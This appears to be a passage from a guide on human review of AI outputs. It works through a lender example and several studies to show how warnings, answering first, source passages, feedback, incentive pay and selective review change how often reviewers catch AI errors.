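| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, last study | 12 technology employees | Half, made by the agent | Wrong answer rejected | 54% with either display | 8% with the ordinary record, 0% with the new display |

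## Test whether a change in the review raises the catch rate

An office that finds its catch rate too low can change the instructions, when reviewers see the AI's answer, what else is on the screen, how it pays reviewers, or which cases they review. Researchers have studied all of these changes, and some that sound sensible had no detectable benefit.

### More errors corrected at an acceptable cost

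Since a checker can raise her catch rate just by rejecting more figures, a remedy has to prevent more harm than it causes, including the cost of any extra time:

net benefit = (extra errors corrected × harm of each) − (extra right answers spoiled × harm of each) − cost of extra time

Suppose the lender tries two remedies on a batch of 10,000 figures, 500 of them wrong. A warning about AI mistakes makes the original clerk as ready to reject figures as her suspicious colleague. Showing the relevant line of the borrower's report beside each figure makes her better at telling correct figures from wrong ones, but she takes five seconds longer per figure.

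| | No change | Warning | Source line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 60% | 80% | 70% |
| False alarm rate | 7% | 20% | 6% |
| Errors corrected | 270 | 360 | 315 |
| Right figures made wrong | 285 | 814 | 244 |
| Wrong figures at the end | 515 | 954 | 429 |
| Extra time | | None | 14 hours |

The warning raises the catch rate more, but it nearly doubles the number of wrong figures. The source line takes 14 hours of work and leaves 86 fewer wrong figures, which is about ten minutes per error avoided. That time is well spent if a wrong figure costs the lender hundreds of euros, but not if it costs a few cents.

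The lender can get these numbers from a controlled experiment with and without each remedy. It should repeat the measurement a few weeks later, because people may stop reading a warning once they get used to it.

### Answer before seeing the AI's answer

If the clerk has to find a figure in the report before she sees the system's figure, the system can't draw her attention to the wrong column. Researchers call this cognitive forcing, a design that makes people think about a case before they can accept the AI's answer.

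In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) had 48 participants each classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, in four blocks of ten. The authors call the participants physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. A random half saw the AI's verdict before they listened. The others gave their own answer first, then saw the verdict and could change their answer.

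The researchers edited the verdicts so that the AI was right 90% of the time in the first block, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and never in the last. In the last block, the pictures of the sound also came from different recordings, as an extra clue that the system had broken down.

Participants' final accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every AI verdict in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so the 58% is both a catch rate and a correction rate. It was 65% for participants who saw the AI's verdict first and 52%, about the same as chance, for those who answered first.

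The published averages and spreads give a 95% interval for that difference from about 2 points in favour of answering first to 27 points against it. Answering first may have done no harm in that block, but it is unlikely to have helped much.

The participants who answered first gave first answers that were about equally accurate in all four blocks. In the last three blocks, answers given with the AI's help were less accurate than these first answers, so some people must have abandoned a right answer. The participants who answered first also became less confident in their first answers, although those answers had not got worse. Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 did so when the researchers asked about changes.

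The instructions may help explain this, because they gave the AI's accuracy as 96%, based on published results for a similar system. Suppose a physician who is right 80% of the time hears a murmur, and the AI classifies the sound as normal. If she believes the 96% figure and their errors are independent, the odds are 6 to 1 that the AI is right, so it makes sense for her to change her answer, whether or not she wrote it down first. To have a reason to keep her answer, she needed to know that the AI was no longer 96% accurate.

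Schlicker and colleagues suggest two possible standards for successful oversight: the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone, or they do no worse than the person alone. The participants failed the first standard when the AI was good, scoring 81% when the AI alone scored 90%, and failed the second when the AI was bad. But the blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness could have contributed to the decline. The last block also had no correct verdicts, so its false alarm rate can't be measured.

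Cognitive forcing did better in an earlier experiment. According to Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that it significantly reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations of the AI's advice, although people often found the most effective designs frustrating. The results may differ partly because the two studies used different comparisons. Explanations can make people trust wrong advice, so cognitive forcing may look better when compared with explanations than with the plain verdicts used in the heart-sound trial.

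#### Questions about an AI's plan

Ghosh and colleagues tested cognitive forcing on plans, the lists of steps that an AI system proposes before or during a task. They had 214 people review an AI's plan and draft for each of five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews. Three of the plans contained a planted error: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps.

After a first look at the plan, one group had to identify an assumption behind one of its steps. A second group had to consider what would happen if the most important step failed or changed. A third did both, and a fourth just pressed "Proceed". The researchers then checked whether people's written feedback identified the planted error.

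The group that looked for assumptions missed the fewest errors, and the group that considered a failed step missed the most. That difference was statistically significant, but neither group differed significantly from the people who just pressed "Proceed", so the comparison does not establish that either question is better than none.

A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, appears to contradict the first. Looking for assumptions more than halved the odds of accurate feedback in this analysis, compared with pressing "Proceed". Feedback was also more accurate on the tasks with errors, whereas in the unadjusted results it was less accurate on those tasks. Both reversals would make sense if the second analysis mistakenly counted inaccurate feedback as accurate, in which case looking for assumptions helped. Unless the researchers resolve the contradiction,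 the experiment is weak evidence either way.

Staff opinion would not show whether a change raises the catch rate. People rated the question about a failed step as more helpful, but the group that answered it missed the most errors.

### Explanations and source passages

An explanation could help a checker spot bad reasoning, or it could make a wrong answer more convincing. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) describes a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Image-based explanations did not significantly protect the clinicians from following the AI's wrong advice. Such explanations usually highlight the part of an image that influenced the AI. Recognising that the highlighted area is irrelevant may take the same expertise as recognising that the diagnosis is wrong.

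Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested explanations on work much like the clerk's. Participants checked details that an AI had extracted from three news articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place and what it found. About 30% of the answers were wrong. For example, the answer given for the location of a study in Scotland was Alberta, Canada.

One group checked the answers against the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that a keyword search ranked as most relevant, and a third saw a language model's explanation of the answer. The paragraphs and the explanations both made people faster. People with the three paragraphs judged the answers about as accurately as people with the full article, but people with explanations accepted more answers and were less likely to detect errors.

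The researchers' prompt probably contributed to this result. They told the model to justify each answer, whether right or wrong. The model sometimes explained why a wrong answer was wrong instead, and the researchers kept those explanations. Telling the model to look for evidence against each answer might have helped people more, but it might also have led the model to invent objections to right answers.

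The result is consistent with Jain and colleagues' finding that people benefited from seeing an AI's evidence without its verdict. But source passages can also mislead. Irons and colleagues included the AI's answer in their keyword search. If the lender did the same and the AI's answer was the wrong figure of €3.8 million, the search would favour the line with the previous year's figure, 3.8, and might leave out the line with 4.6. The clerk would then see a passage that seemed to confirm the error. The lender could avoid this by searching for the label and the year instead of the value.

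Some answers depend on several parts of a document. Irons and colleagues found preliminary evidence that people relied on the AI less appropriately when answers were complex, and they suggest that the full text may be better for such answers. An office could show the clerk a passage for simple figures and require her to open the whole report for complex answers, then compare her catch rates on the two.

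### Warnings and feedback

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, Vicente and Matute (2026) asked people to diagnose an invented disease from pictures of tissue. Participants classified 60 samples with an AI's help and then 25 without it. The correct diagnosis depended on which of two colours most of the cells were, so people could easily judge it for themselves. The AI was biased, making only false positive errors for some participants and only false negative ones for others.

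In the first experiment, with 175 students, some read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, some that it was right 80% of the time, and some nothing about its accuracy. The two statements mean the same thing, but the one about errors did more to stop students from following wrong suggestions. It also made them less likely to repeat the AI's bias when they later worked alone. In a second experiment, a general warning that AI can be wrong or biased also reduced this later bias.

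The third experiment added a group that worked without the AI from the start. People who had both the AI's help and the warning still made more errors than this group. The warning gave some protection, but in this easy task people would have done better without the AI.

Vicente and Matute cite conflicting work by Kim and Song, in which information about an AI's accuracy made people less willing to accept its advice, whether the information emphasised errors or successes. One of the tasks was the Desert Survival Problem, in which people choose what to keep after a crash in the desert and can't check the answer by looking. In the tissue task, anyone who became suspicious could look at the colours again. A warning may help most when people have the evidence in front of them and know how to read it. Otherwise, they may simply reject more right answers.

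Feedback gives people specific information about the AI they are using. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people answer 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discuss five of them with a chatbot. In the first four conversations, the chatbot argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The researchers measured how often it persuaded people in the fifth. The table compares the most and least accurate chatbots.

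| Chatbot's record in the first four conversations | Persuaded, with feedback on earlier answers | Persuaded, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

People learned to ignore a chatbot that was always wrong when they got feedback, but the researchers found no reliable difference between the two chatbots when people got none. The heart-sound trial also didn't tell participants whether each answer was right. Those who answered first could see that they disagreed with the AI more and more often, but not whether they or the AI was wrong.

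The chatbot's argument in the fifth conversation could be true or false, so the 21% is not a miss rate. Jones and colleagues also found little evidence that true claims persuaded people more than false ones, except when people were already very confident in their own answer. People therefore learned from feedback how much to trust the chatbot in general, but may not have become better at judging its claims. In signal detection terms, feedback changed their threshold more clearly than their d′.

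That is useful when a system has broken down. But a clerk whose system is right on 95% of figures would mostly be told that it was right, and she might learn to approve everything. Feedback on the individual errors she missed could teach her more, because it would show her what she overlooked. In the coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues, people fixed more silent defects after the researchers showed them their earlier results. An office seldom knows the right answer soon enough to give such feedback on ordinary work, but it can give it immediately on seeded errors.

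### Pay people to stay vigilant

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argue that good oversight becomes more expensive as AI errors become rarer. According to a summary by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply because almost every output they check is correct.

An invented example, separate from the professors' model, shows how this could happen. Suppose that checking a batch of forms properly takes €10 worth of effort and finds every error. The lender can't observe the clerk's effort, but it eventually learns of any error she misses, so it pays her a bonus for each batch unless she misses one.

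If 20% of batches contain an error, a clerk who skips the check loses the bonus one time in five. The bonus has to be at least €50 for that risk to outweigh the effort she saves. If only 2% of batches contain an error, she loses the bonus one time in 50, so it has to be at least €500:

minimum bonus = cost of effort / share of batches with an error

The table assumes that each missed error costs the lender €5,000.

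| Batches with an error | Minimum bonus per batch | Expected loss per batch without checking | Cheaper choice for the lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | €50 | €1,000 | Pay for checking |
| 2% | €500 | €100 | Leave the batch unchecked |
| 0.2% | €5,000 | €10 | Leave the batch unchecked |

At an error rate of 2%, checking takes €10 of effort and prevents an expected loss of €100, so it is worth doing. But the lender would have to pay €500 to make sure the clerk did it, so it saves money by leaving the batch unchecked and losing €100 on average. That is still twice its total cost with the less reliable system. Bastani and Cachon conclude that an organisation may rationally delay a better AI system, accept its occasional failures, or prefer a worse system that keeps people engaged.

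One remedy they recommend is AI that is predictably strong on some tasks and weak on others. Suppose all the errors in the 2% case occur in a recognisable tenth of the batches, such as those with badly scanned reports. Then 20% of those batches contain an error, so a €50 bonus is enough. The lender pays an average of €5 per batch across all batches.

Seeded errors could have a similar effect. If the lender planted an error in one in five batches, a clerk who skipped the check would lose her bonus about as often as she would with the worst system in the table. The lender would have to keep planting errors to preserve the incentive.

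The example leaves out people who check carefully because they take pride in their work, although Bastani and Cachon doubt that professional norms are enough to keep people careful when the AI rarely fails. It also assumes that a larger bonus makes people check more carefully, which Beck and colleagues could not properly test because their bonus was small.

### Send people only the uncertain cases

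Another remedy is to have people check only some cases. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) presents a method for deciding which cases an AI should settle alone and which it should pass to a person. The method applies to questions with two possible answers, such as whether a statement is true.

The AI first has to give a calibrated probability for each statement, which means that 70% of the statements it rates at 70% are true. If the probability is x, anyone who follows the AI will be right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The researchers then show people the AI's probability and measure V(x), how often they decide correctly at each value of x. The AI decides wherever following it would be right more often than V(x), and a person decides otherwise.

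To estimate V(x), they had 1,501 Americans each check 30 statements based on Wikipedia. Participants saw a probability from GPT-4o, could search the web, and earned 35 cents for each right answer plus a chance to win $20. After each statement, they learned whether they were right.

| AI's probability that the statement is true | Accuracy from following the AI | Accuracy of people who see the probability |
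|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 50% | 50% | 62% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

People did better than the AI when it was uncertain and worse when it was confident, so the rule was to give people only the statements that the AI rated between 33% and 69%. Agarwal and colleagues tested this rule and several alternatives in a second experiment, in which each person worked under five arrangements. The last column averages people's time over all statements, including those they never saw.

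| Who decides | Accuracy | Time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 73.3% | None |
| People without the AI's probability | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People with the AI's probability | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| AI when confident, otherwise people with its probability | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without its probability for each statement | 74.7% | 16 seconds |

Selective review was 2.6 points more accurate than having people decide every case with the AI's help, and it took less than half the time. Showing people the AI's probability on the uncertain cases made no significant difference. When people had to decide every case, showing the probability as one of three levels worked as well as showing the exact figure (72.5% against 72.3%), so a red, yellow and green display may be enough.

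People did worse than the AI on confident cases mainly because they overrated their own information. For example, 29% of the statements they rated as definitely false were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting people's distrust of the AI would have added only 0.1. In the earlier radiology study by Agarwal, Moehring and others, the main problem was that radiologists gave the AI too little weight. The researchers suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs may misjudge their own abilities but trust outside advice.

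These results seem to conflict with the heart-sound trial, where people followed the AI too much, but the two groups had different information. The fact-checkers saw an accurate probability for each statement, while the heart-sound participants had a single accuracy figure that soon became badly wrong. An office that uses selective review therefore has to keep checking that the AI's probabilities are accurate.

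The method also assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, whatever the mix of cases behind it. This was approximately true in the experiment. The method predicted the accuracy of all five arrangements to within 1.6 points when the researchers used V(x) from the first experiment. It underestimated the accuracy of people who did not see individual probabilities, probably because statements that were easy for the AI were also slightly easier for them. The predictions could be much worse where people and the AI find the same cases difficult.

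#### A better AI leaves less for people to add

Agarwal and colleagues also used V(x) to predict results with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which could search the web. The model alone was right on 86.4% of a sample of 5,000 statements. They predicted that accuracy would be 83.0% if people decided every case with the model's help. With selective review, 13.9% of cases would go to people and accuracy would be 86.7%, only 0.3 percentage points higher than the model alone.

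Nobody tested these predictions on people, who might respond differently to a newer model. The researchers also examined 20 of the model's apparent errors and found that 12 came from wrong or ambiguous reference answers. A predicted gain of 0.3 points is too small to trust with reference answers of that quality.

#### Fewer errors with a lower catch rate

Selective review can reduce the number of errors even while lowering the catch rate. Suppose the lender's system assigns high confidence to 8,000 of its 10,000 figures, of which 100 are wrong, and low confidence to the other 2,000, of which 400 are wrong. The clerk's own rates stay the same.

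| | Clerk checks all 10,000 | Clerk checks the 2,000 uncertain figures |
|---|---|---|
| System's errors caught | 300 of 500 (60%) | 240 of 500 (48%) |
| System's errors corrected | 270 | 216 |
| Right figures made wrong | 285 | 48 |
| Wrong figures at the end | 515 | 332 |

With selective review, she corrects 54 fewer errors but also changes 237 fewer correct figures to wrong ones, in about a fifth of the time. The lender should still find out how serious the 100 confident errors are, because nobody will now catch them. If they are much more serious than ordinary errors, selective review could do more harm than checking everything.

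The lender also has to make sure these errors stay rare. In Shi and colleagues' study, the models were often confident when they were wrong, and a system can become less accurate without becoming less confident. A random audit of the unchecked figures would reveal such a change. At the current rate, an auditor who checked 500 of the 8,000 would expect to find about six errors.
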